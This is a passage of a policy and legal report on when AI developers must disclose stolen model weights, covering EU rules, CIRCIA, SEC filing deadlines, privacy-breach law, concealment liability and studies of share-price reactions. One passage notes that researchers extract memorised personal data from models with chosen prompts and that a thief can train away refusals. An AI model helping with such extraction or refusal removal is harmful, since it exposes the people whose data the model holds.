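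After the first report, the code requires the developer to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. Since a developer cannot recall stolen weights, it might have to agree with the AI Office on when a theft counts as resolved.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers theft. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it meets the act's requirements. It could argue more easily than the signatories that a theft without injuries is not reportable.

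The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

The Commission must keep confidential information in these reports secret, but Arnold and Llerena note that it can share the information with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. They urge the United States to use this option. Without such an agreement, the Commission could learn of the theft of an American company's model while the US government knew nothing about it.

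The EU rules may also miss some of the most sensitive models. The act covers models that companies put on the EU market, so a prototype built only for internal use could fall outside it. OpenAI said one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was such a prototype.

### US federal law

No general federal law in force requires an AI company to report the theft of its weights. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) may change that. Congress passed it in 2022, after the SolarWinds hack and a ransomware attack on the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. Those attacks had raised concerns that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

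Those duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed one in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, which was still reviewing it on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

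The 2024 proposal would probably cover the test case. It applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses or meet other criteria for their sector. A leading AI developer would probably qualify by size alone. Reportable incidents include a substantial loss of confidentiality, which seems to cover the copying of a company's most valuable files. The company would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing the theft had occurred, whether or not anyone was hurt.

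The final rule may be narrower. Many commenters on the proposal asked CISA to cover fewer companies and to align the rule more closely with other federal requirements. An AI developer could also argue that it belongs to none of the listed sectors, since the proposal does not name AI developers as a category.

A developer can already report voluntarily. CISA introduced a more detailed form in November 2026 that asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. An existing program for critical infrastructure information allows the agency to protect what a company submits from disclosure.

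Defense contracts create a narrower duty. A standard clause requires contractors to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause covers incidents that affect protected military information, the systems that hold it, or the contractor's ability to provide support the department considers operationally critical. Contractors must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department asks for them.

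The duty to report a theft would then depend on where the developer kept the weights. The clause would probably apply if the thief took a version trained on controlled military data, but probably not if the weights came from a commercial network that held no protected military information, even if the Pentagon used the same model. Companies with classified contracts have further reporting duties, but these also depend on which systems and information the intruder reached.

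If CISA's final rule leaves out AI developers, a company with no relevant government contract could have a frontier model stolen and not have to report it to any federal agency. The White House's 2026 AI policy framework would not change this, because it does not include public incident reporting.

### Should the duty to report wait for harm?

Writing about the Hugging Face incident, Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws are far too narrow because three of the four kinds of reportable event require actual harm. A government hardly needs a report to find out about a disaster that has killed dozens of people, but it could learn a great deal from an earlier report. They think companies should have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt.

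They also argue that the laws put the steps in the wrong order. A developer often has to know whether an event caused harm, or shows a higher risk of it, before it knows whether it must report, but investigators may need the report to find that out. After a theft, the developer can see what left its network, while an intelligence agency may be better able to see where the copy went. If they don't share this information, they may both fail to connect the theft to a later attack.

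Arnold and Llerena accept narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They think companies can handle reporting a wider range of events to the states, which ask for little more than a date and a brief description. If an early report would interfere with the response, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later.

There are reasonable arguments for a narrow trigger. Hochul's complaint about vague obligations has some merit, because two honest companies could disagree about whether a theft shows an increased risk of critical harm. It is usually easier to establish that someone has died. Even California's July draft, which covered any unauthorized access to weights, could have produced trivial reports, such as one about an engineer who opened a file with the wrong permissions.

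This is a good argument for defining theft carefully, but not for waiting for an injury. California could have required reports only when a developer reasonably believes that someone outside the company has obtained a usable copy of the weights. That would exclude the careless engineer and still cover the test case. The harm condition is also less clear than it looks, because the developer has to work out whether its stolen model caused a particular death, which is much harder than confirming that the death occurred.

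Business groups' complaint about the 15-day limit is stronger for thefts than for most incidents, because copying is hard to confirm. But California lets developers amend their reports, and New York starts its deadline only once a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A false alarm does much less damage in a confidential report than in a public announcement.

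A better argument for narrow triggers is that the reports could leak. TechNet and its allies warned that California would need to protect what companies send it from criminals and foreign adversaries. They were referring to regular risk assessments, but the concern applies at least as much to a notice that a particular model's weights have been stolen. If all three states required reports of thefts, a company might have to file with four state offices as well as the AI Office and CISA, and a foreign intelligence service could try to obtain the report from any of them. This is a reason to send the report to one well-protected agency or to limit what it contains. It doesn't justify waiting until someone has been injured, because the same report would then go to the same offices.

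Companies might also avoid looking for thefts if they had to report any they found. Any rule triggered by what a company knows creates some incentive not to find out. The harm condition does too, because a developer would have to report if it traced its stolen model to an attack, but not if it stopped looking first. Minimum security and monitoring requirements would address this problem more directly than a narrow definition.

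The EU code is the best evidence that earlier reporting is workable. Several leading American developers have agreed to report exfiltrated weights to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. They may have agreed partly because they would otherwise have had to prove their compliance in some other way. Still, a company that can prepare such a report for the AI Office could send a similar one to an American agency with little extra work.

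### The reporting duties compared

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does it become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Theft of weights that causes death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | No; exempt from records requests, with anonymized annual summaries |
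| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | Office within the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | No; exempt from records requests, with anonymized annual summaries from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | State emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Not on filing |
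| EU AI Act, Article 55, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Serious incident; unclear whether theft alone qualifies | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No; confidentiality rules apply |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No; confidentiality rules apply |
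| CIRCIA, final rule pending | Substantial cyber incident; theft alone would probably qualify under the 2024 proposal | 72 hours | CISA | No; exempt from federal records requests |
| US defense contracts | Incident affecting protected military information, the systems that hold it, or critical support | 72 hours | Defense Department | Not on filing |

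## When must a developer tell investors, customers or the public?

US law does not require a developer to warn the general public that someone has stolen its weights. But a company listed on a US stock exchange must publicly announce a theft that would matter to its investors. Other laws require companies to notify people whose personal data a thief has taken, and some customers have a right to notice under their contracts. The developer in the test case, whose weights an intruder copied without hurting anyone, could, if listed, have to announce the theft within days even if it had nothing to report to California.

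### The SEC's four-day deadline

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to announce major events, such as the departure of a chief executive, on Form 8-K. A rule that took effect in September 2023 added Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents (SEC, 2023). A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important.

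The deadline runs from that determination, not from the discovery of the intrusion. The SEC requires companies to make the determination without unreasonable delay. A company would break this rule if it postponed a board meeting to delay the decision. It could also break the rule by waiting for a complete investigation when it already knows that the intruder took its most valuable information.

Copying weights without permission fits the rule's definition of an incident, which includes any unauthorized event on a company's systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality of the information on them. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the company, including likely ones. The company can leave out technical details about its systems, their weaknesses and its planned response if publishing them would hinder its efforts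 to fix the problem.

The SEC proposed that every filing state whether the intruder had stolen data and whether the incident was over. It dropped both requirements after critics warned that detailed filings would help attackers. The developer's filing could therefore leave out which flaw the thief used, which servers held the weights and how its staff noticed the copying.

The developer probably couldn't leave the weights out of its filing, because a statement that an intruder had reached "certain proprietary information" would omit the fact that made the incident material. If the developer does not yet know how much the thief took, it can file what it knows, but it must amend the filing within four business days of learning the rest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

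### Would a theft matter to investors?

Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep serving its customers and has lost no revenue on the day it discovers the theft. Any argument that the theft is material has to rest on what may happen later.

US courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability and its likely size relative to the whole company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft has a one-in-ten chance of costing a developer $200 billion in value, perhaps because a rival catches up. The expected loss is $20 billion, which is 2 percent of a company worth $1 trillion but only 0.5 percent of one worth $4 trillion. No court would apply the formula so mechanically, but the same theft could be material for the smaller company and not for the larger one.

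Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could each reasonably conclude that the theft of one model would not change an investor's view, because they earn most of their money from advertising, software, shopping and cloud computing. This would be especially reasonable if the company planned to replace the model within months. But the SEC tells companies to consider more than immediate financial losses. Harm to reputation, customer relationships or competitiveness can be material, as can the possibility of lawsuits or investigations. All three companies have also told investors that AI is central to their future, which would make it harder to argue that the theft of their best model was immaterial.

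Anthropic would have much more trouble calling such a theft immaterial, because it makes nearly all its money from its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion. He also takes Anthropic to be claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A rival that stole Anthropic's strongest unreleased model could also use it to build better AI.

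Banerjee's doubts about the value of stolen weights, described earlier, are a reasonable reply. If a thief can't undercut the developer's prices and the copy will be out of date within months, investors may have little to fear. Even Anthropic could then be justified in leaving the theft of an old model out of its filings. The argument is much weaker for its newest model, because investors would also want to know whether customers might leave or governments might intervene.

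A developer that can't decide whether a theft is material could announce it under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures, without conceding that it is material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. Greenberg Traurig found that companies have since reported more of their lesser incidents under Item 8.01.

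The materiality test exists to protect investors, so danger to anyone else counts only as far as it affects the company's value. A stolen model might help someone build a weapon without hurting the developer's profits. If the company could show that investors would not care, it would have no duty under Item 1.05 to disclose the theft, however dangerous the model was.

### Which developers must comply

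Item 1.05 applies to Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which have been publicly traded for years. It also applies to SpaceX, which owns xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026) and went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026).

Anthropic became subject to Item 1.05 in November 2026. The SEC declared its registration effective on November 18, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The rule did not apply merely because the company had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. If Anthropic had discovered a theft in the three weeks between filing and effectiveness, it would probably have had to add the theft to the registration statement or postpone the sale, because a company that sells shares to the public is liable for material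 omissions from that document.

OpenAI still appears to be a private company, so Item 1.05 does not apply to it. But it could face a fraud claim if it misled private investors about a theft while selling them shares. The theft might become public through Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its cloud and owns a large stake in the company. The SEC refused to exempt incidents on third-party systems from disclosure. Whether the cloud provider, its customer, both or neither must disclose depends on the circumstances.

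Foreign companies listed in New York, such as Alibaba, have a lighter duty. They must tell American investors about a material incident only if they disclose or publicize it elsewhere.

Going public also makes it harder for a developer to warn only selected companies about a theft. A separate SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars a company from selectively giving important information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. Google and Microsoft, two developers that Anthropic might want to warn, both bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Anthropic could still warn them, but it should first get them to agree to keep the information confidential, because Regulation FD then does not apply.

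### The national-security delay

A company cannot postpone an Item 1.05 filing just because it is still investigating or the police have asked it to wait. Only the US Attorney General can authorize a delay, by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The process works as follows:

1. The company takes its request to the FBI, ideally before it decides that the incident is material and at the latest as soon as it does. The FBI will not process a late request.
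2. The FBI collects the facts, consults other agencies and refers the request to the Justice Department.
3. If the Attorney General agrees, the department notifies the SEC in writing. If no decision arrives before the four business days are up, the company has to file.
4. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the original deadline. The Attorney General can add up to 30 more if the risk continues.
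5. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days. This last extension is available only for national security and not for public safety.

The three periods add up to 120 days. If the developer decides on Monday, March 1, 2027, that the theft is material, its filing is due on Friday, March 5. The delays could move that date to April 4, then May 4 and finally July 3. Any further delay would require a special exemption from the SEC.

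AT&T was the first company publicly known to receive a delay. It learned on April 19, 2024, that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. The stolen files listed the calls and texts of nearly all its wireless customers over about six months of 2022, but not their content. The Justice Department approved one delay on May 9 and another on June 5. AT&T filed its Form 8-K on July 12, 84 days after it learned of the claim, and said that law enforcement had caught at least one person.

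In the same filing, AT&T said the incident had not materially affected its operations and was unlikely to affect its finances. Google might well say something similar about the theft of a Gemini model.

In deciding whether to allow a delay, the Justice Department considers the danger of announcing an incident rather than the danger of the incident itself. A stolen model's ability to help design weapons would therefore not be enough on its own to justify a delay. The department could more easily justify one if an announcement would expose an unpatched software flaw or reveal to the thief that US intelligence was watching.

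An intelligence agency might want to keep such surveillance secret for much longer than 120 days. An older SEC rule requires companies to keep classified information out of their filings, with no time limit. That rule could cover what the agency knows about the thief. It would be harder to apply to a transfer that the developer found in its own logs, because the government would first need authority to classify that information.

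### The effort to repeal Item 1.05

On May 22, 2025, banking and securities trade groups petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule. They included the American Bankers Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), according to RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* (2025). The groups argued that the rule added to an already complex set of reporting duties and could force companies to disclose incidents while attacks were still under way. They also said ransomware gangs could exploit the disclosures.

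According to LexBlog, the groups complained that incomplete early filings expose companies to class actions. They said that if the SEC repealed Item 1.05, investors would still have other protections, including the general duty to disclose material risks and the option to report incidents under Item 8.01. Repeal would give a developer much more freedom to delay disclosure.

As a fallback, the groups suggested bringing the SEC's definition of an incident closer to the one that bank regulators use. Bank regulators define an incident as an event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, which would include the copying of model weights. But banks have to report an incident only if it is likely to materially disrupt their business. If the SEC adopted that test too, a developer could argue that it didn't have to report the theft because copying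 the weights hadn't disrupted its business.

By September 2025 the SEC had given no sign that it would soon repeal the rule, though RANE noted that the agency's new chairman, Paul Atkins, favored lighter regulation and might enforce it less. The rule was still in force in April 2026, when SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked the SEC to extend any changes to foreign companies. The SEC appears not to have repealed the rule as of early December 2026, so developers should assume that the four-day deadline applies.

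### When personal data is involved

State breach-notification laws usually don't require a developer to disclose the theft of model weights alone. California passed the first of these laws in 2002 so that people could protect themselves against identity theft, and every state now has one. The details vary, but they typically apply when someone obtains a person's name together with something like a Social Security number, a driver's license number or bank details. A file of weights does not normally identify anybody in this way. OpenAI's executives gave a similar reason for keeping quiet about the 2023 breach.

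An intruder who reaches the weights may take other files too. Theft of account records with passwords would require notice under many state laws. Chatbot logs are a harder case, because one user may have asked only for recipes while another pasted in a medical record. The developer might have to search millions of conversations to learn whom to notify. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to tell residents, with some extra time allowed to establish how far the breach went.

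Even then, the notice might not reveal the theft of the model. California law requires a general description of the breach and the types of personal information involved. A developer could tell customers that an intruder had taken their account details without mentioning the stolen weights, though the omission would look bad if it were later discovered.

Weights can also contain personal data because language models memorize some of their training text. Researchers have used carefully chosen prompts to extract names, email addresses and phone numbers from models. A thief who has trained away the model's refusals can run any number of such prompts.

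In 2024 California amended its main privacy law to say that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of producing it. The state's breach-notification law defines personal information more narrowly, and no court appears to have decided whether that definition covers stolen weights.

European regulators have considered in more depth whether stolen weights contain personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numbers that represent statistical relationships, and that none of these numbers refers to a particular person. A model may output someone's phone number, but that does not prove it stored the number as a record. On this view, the theft of weights alone cannot be a breach of personal data.

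The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the methods that people are reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model.

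The Board's opinion should carry more weight than Hamburg's paper, because it is meant to get national authorities to apply the law consistently. It also fits a theft better, because Hamburg's argument is about how a model stores information, and a person whose phone number the thief can extract is exposed however the model stores it. The Board set a test but did not rule on any particular model, so a developer would need its own evidence of how much its model had memorized. It should gather that evidence by running extraction tests before a theft, since it will have little time afterward.

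The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours, where feasible, from becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority. The company need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, which may be the case if the stolen model memorized only facts that are easy to find online. The risk is greater if the developer trained the model on private conversations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

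If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. A developer could hardly notify everyone whose details its model might have memorized, because it would not know who they were. Where individual notices would take disproportionate effort, the GDPR requires a public communication instead. European privacy law could therefore force a developer to announce a weight theft even if it had no shareholders to inform. A delay granted by the US Attorney General would not suspend that duty.

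No regulator is known to have applied the GDPR this way to stolen weights, and a developer would have reasonable grounds to contest it. But ignoring the possibility would be a considerable risk, since the fine for failing to notify can reach 2 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €10 million, whichever is higher.

### What customers can demand

Business customers often negotiate a right to be notified of security breaches. The terms are mostly private, but they usually cover unauthorized access to the customer's own data, so if a thief copied only the developer's weights, the customer might have no right to notice. A customer that paid to adapt a model to its own records would have a stronger claim to notice, because the adapted weights might belong to it or contain its data.

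Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, a criminal group stole account and billing information along with credentials. In the second, hackers attacked a cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines on October 24, where they gained access to billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. It is unclear from Greig's description whether they reached any adapted models.

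Fireworks said it had notified all affected customers. One of them, the software company Notion, said it first heard on November 2. That was 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first breach and nine days after the hackers reached the development machines. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the hackers might have accessed data belonging to Notion's own customers.

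The notice period in Notion's contract with Fireworks is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fireworks gave notice late. Notion published its own account, including the dates. A developer that tells its customers about a stolen model should expect some of them to publish accounts too, particularly those with their own customers to inform.

### When silence becomes concealment

A company that has no duty to disclose a theft may keep quiet, but it may not mislead people about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a half-truth, but not over pure silence, under the main federal rule against securities fraud. This gives listed companies limited protection, because they must regularly describe their risks, and it is hard to do that without saying something about security.

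A company can mislead investors by warning that hackers "could" steal its models when it knows that they already have, because readers will assume that no theft has occurred. In 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed and did not mention the flaw. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over those statements, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The Supreme Court heard arguments in a similar case against Facebook that year but dismissed the appeal without deciding whether such warnings are misleading.

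Anthropic worded one of its warnings more carefully, saying in its registration statement that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). That warning is about misuse, but a company whose weights had been stolen could use the same wording. Few investors would be satisfied with it, though, if the stolen model was the company's best.

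The SEC has also punished companies for playing down breaches. In October 2024 it settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast over their statements about the SolarWinds hack, according to RiskTemplate's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* (2026). Unisys, which paid $4 million, had called its risks hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had copied gigabytes of data. Mimecast, which paid $990,000, is the closest parallel to an AI developer because the intruder stole some of its source code. Mimecast disclosed the theft, but the SEC said it had not explained what kind of code the intruder took. A developer could make the same mistake by announcing the theft of "a model" without saying that it was its newest.

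These penalties are tiny for a leading AI company, and the SEC may not bring many more such cases. Two of its five commissioners dissented from the October settlements, arguing that the agency was second-guessing companies over details investors would not have cared about. In November 2025, under Atkins, the SEC dropped what remained of its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself. Shareholders can still sue, and Alphabet's settlement with its shareholders was nearly ninety times what Unisys paid the SEC.

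Executives can also face criminal charges. In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to the FTC under oath days before. He did not tell the FTC about the new breach. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

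Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means actively concealing a serious crime that one knows about. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

Misprision and obstruction can both apply to the theft of model weights, which is also a felony, even though the Uber breach involved personal data. An AI executive who only failed to report the theft would not be guilty of misprision, which requires an act of concealment, such as paying the thief to sign a false statement. The obstruction charge depended on an open federal investigation, so an executive would face the most legal risk if an agency was already investigating the company's security when the weights were stolen.

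## What would disclosure cost the developer?

Where the law lets a developer keep quiet about a theft, the decision is partly about money. A public statement could prompt lawsuits, worry customers and lower the share price. Silence avoids those costs unless someone else reveals the theft, in which case the developer may also face further costs for having hidden it. The developer bears the damage from the theft itself, such as sales lost to a rival that runs the stolen model, whether or not it tells anyone.

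### How share prices react to breaches

Economists usually estimate the cost of bad news with an event study. They use the rest of the market to predict how a company's shares would have moved over a few days without the news, then compare that with how the shares actually moved.

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) covers 307 attacks on US companies from 2005 to 2017 and compares share prices for 165 of them. Shares fell by an average of 0.84 percent over three days. When hackers took personal financial information, such as credit card numbers, the fall was 1.09 percent, which was statistically significant. When they took only other personal data, it was 0.23 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

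Legal penalties, investigations and repairs accounted for less than 7 percent of the lost value in the 21 attacks for which the researchers had cost figures. Investors presumably also expected the companies to lose business or reputation. But the researchers chose those 21 attacks partly because the companies' share prices had fallen, so the gap between lost value and known costs is probably smaller for a typical attack.

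More recent studies disagree about whether there is any average effect. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined incidents reported in the news from 2012 to 2022 and found an average fall in share price of 0.89 percent, but this was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the tendency of similar companies' shares to move together. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3 percent.

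*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 filings under Item 1.05, the SEC rule on material cybersecurity incidents. Shares fell by an average of 3.07 percent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 percent on average, while those of larger companies rose 0.43 percent. The result for larger companies offers only limited reassurance to a leading AI developer, because Block did not subtract overall market movements. He also sorted companies by their current size, so a company whose shares kept falling after a breach was more likely to count as small.

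### Does this apply to stolen models?

Most of this research covers customer data because of the state notification laws described earlier. Kamiya and colleagues chose to study personal-data breaches for that reason. Companies can more easily hide thefts of designs or source code, so researchers see fewer of those cases and cannot tell how typical the ones they see are.

A developer whose model weights are stolen may owe its customers nothing, unlike a retailer that loses credit card numbers and has to compensate people and win back shoppers. But a competitor or a foreign government now has the developer's main product.

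Criminal cases over trade secrets are a closer comparison. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) studied 103 thefts from listed companies that led to US federal charges between 1996 and 2020. The average effect on share price was close to zero over the 11 trading days around the first public report.

Losses were larger than average in some types of case. Shares fell by about 2.3 percent when the thief was an outsider, and by about the same when the secrets were worth at least $12 million. They fell by 6 to 7 percent when one of the defendants was a corporation, which could use the secrets immediately. The theft of a frontier model could fit all three descriptions. However, only seven cases had a corporate defendant, and the results for outsiders and valuable secrets were statistically significant in some tests but not others. News of criminal charges may also come with news of an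 arrest, which would limit the fall in share price, whereas a developer announcing a theft by an unknown hacker would have no arrest to report.

The theft itself may cost much more than the announcement. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, assembled 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against companies, 126 of them successful. Within five years of a successful theft, victims' revenue was about 40 percent lower than if they had kept pace with other companies in their industry. Failed attempts had no such effect.

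The failed attempts also became public, so if publicity were driving customers away, those companies should have lost revenue too. This suggests that most of the 40 percent comes from the theft, though customers may be more forgiving of a company that caught the thief in time. Kao and Tadepalli also found lasting declines in share returns both after the espionage began and after its announcement, so investors seem to react to the news.

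It is unclear whether an AI developer would lose more or less than these companies. Kao and Tadepalli found the largest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, perhaps because a stolen technology stays valuable there for longer. If so, AI developers would tend to lose less, because their models go out of date quickly. Searle and Vivian found some evidence that share prices react worse at companies that spend heavily on research, which suggests that AI developers would lose more. Both results could hold if investors overreact to thefts from research-heavy companies, but neither is strong enough to settle the question.

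The 2025 theft from F5, which makes software for managing and protecting network traffic, shows how much bad news an announcement can contain. State-backed hackers had spent a long time inside F5's systems. *F5 Security Incident* (Mushahwar, McGee and Kaletka, 2025) reports that they took part of the source code for F5's BIG-IP products, notes on flaws F5 had not yet made public, and some customers' configuration data.

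F5 learned of the intrusion on August 9 and announced it on October 15, after the Justice Department approved a delay. Its shares fell 13.9 percent in two trading days, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors. On October 27 the company forecast revenue growth of no more than 4 percent for the coming year, and the shares dropped another 10.9 percent, to about a quarter below their price before the announcement. In *Class Action Complaint* (2025), investors blame the weak forecast partly on the breach.

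F5's customers had more to fear than an AI developer's customers would. F5's customers run its software inside their own networks, so a thief with its source code and a list of unfixed flaws might be able to attack them directly. Stolen weights do not give the thief a way into the systems of companies that use the model. Those companies might still wonder whether a developer that could not protect its weights can protect their data.

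### When is silence cheaper?

A developer might use a simple model to compare disclosure with silence. Let D be the cost of disclosing now, L the cost if someone else exposes the theft later, and p the probability of exposure. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × L, so it costs less than disclosing only if p is less than D/L.

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) estimates how much share value companies lose when they disclose an attack and when outsiders reveal one they withheld. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. The companies disclosed 143 of the attacks themselves and withheld 47 that outsiders later revealed. Outsiders also found the other 86, which the companies dismissed as immaterial. In roughly the month after the news, share values fell by an average of 0.72 percent for disclosed attacks and 3.56 percent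 for withheld ones.

With those averages, D/L is 0.72/3.56, or about 20 percent. For a developer worth $1 trillion, disclosure would cost $7.2 billion and later exposure $35.6 billion. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, silence has an expected cost of $3.56 billion, about half the cost of disclosing. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is $17.8 billion, more than twice the cost of disclosing.

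The developer would be unwise to rely on that 20 percent. The fall after disclosed attacks was too small to distinguish from zero, and if D is zero, disclosure costs less than concealment at any chance of exposure. The bigger problem is that the two averages come from different attacks at different companies, when D and L should describe the same theft.

Companies seem to have withheld the worse attacks. On a ten-point scale of severity, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. Companies that later published damage estimates put the damage at 1.81 percent of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.62 percent for disclosed ones, although only 32 companies across both groups gave figures. The companies that withheld attacks also had fewer analysts following them and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Their shares might have fallen sharply even if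 they had disclosed at once.

The threshold changes a great deal depending on how much of the difference comes from the attacks themselves:

| Assumption | D | L | Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly averages apply to the same theft | 0.72% | 3.56% | 20% |
| As above, but the company withheld the attack for at least 14 days | 0.72% | 4.83% | 15% |
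| Prompt disclosure of a withheld attack would have cost more, in proportion to the damage estimates | 2.1% | 3.56% | 59% |
| Withheld attacks would have cost just as much if disclosed | 3.56% | 3.56% | 100% |

In the last row, investors do not punish concealment. Being found out costs the developer no more than disclosing the theft would have, so it loses nothing by waiting to see whether anyone finds out. The financial argument for disclosure therefore depends on an extra penalty for hiding the theft.

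Amir and colleagues looked for a penalty for withholding attacks in two ways. Among 38 companies that published damage estimates, shares fell after withheld attacks by about 2.3 percent more than the damage explained, though the evidence was weak. They also compared companies incorporated in states with strict reporting laws with those incorporated elsewhere, because such laws should make companies more likely to disclose an attack without making the attack worse. Companies in the strict states withheld 11.8 percent of attacks, compared with 19 percent elsewhere.

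That comparison showed no penalty for withholding. But the method gave a large positive effect over the first few days and a negative one over the month, which suggests that it can't measure the penalty well. Breach laws also generally depend on where the affected people live, so a company's state of incorporation is a poor guide to what it must report. The share-price evidence doesn't show whether investors punish concealment, but the cases in the previous section suggest that courts and prosecutors sometimes do.

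### Why silence does not give a company away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately set out a well-known argument in 1981 that companies cannot profit from hiding bad news. Suppose investors know that four developers have each suffered a theft, and that the thefts will reduce their values by 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent, but not which developer will lose how much. If no developer discloses its loss, investors mark each one down by the average, 5 percent.

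The developers that lost 2 and 4 percent would do better to disclose their thefts. Investors then know that the other two lost 6 and 8 percent, and mark each down by the average, 7 percent. This leads the developer that lost 6 percent to disclose too. Investors can then work out that the last one lost 8 percent, so it does no better by staying silent than by disclosing.

The argument holds only if investors know that each company has something to report, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that only one developer in twenty has detected a theft, and that disclosing it would cost that developer 8 percent of its value. If all twenty stay silent, investors have reason to mark each down by only 0.4 percent, so the developer that detected the theft loses far less by staying silent. A company gains by disclosing only if the disclosure would lower its value by less than silence does, so companies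 have reason to disclose mild thefts and hide serious ones.

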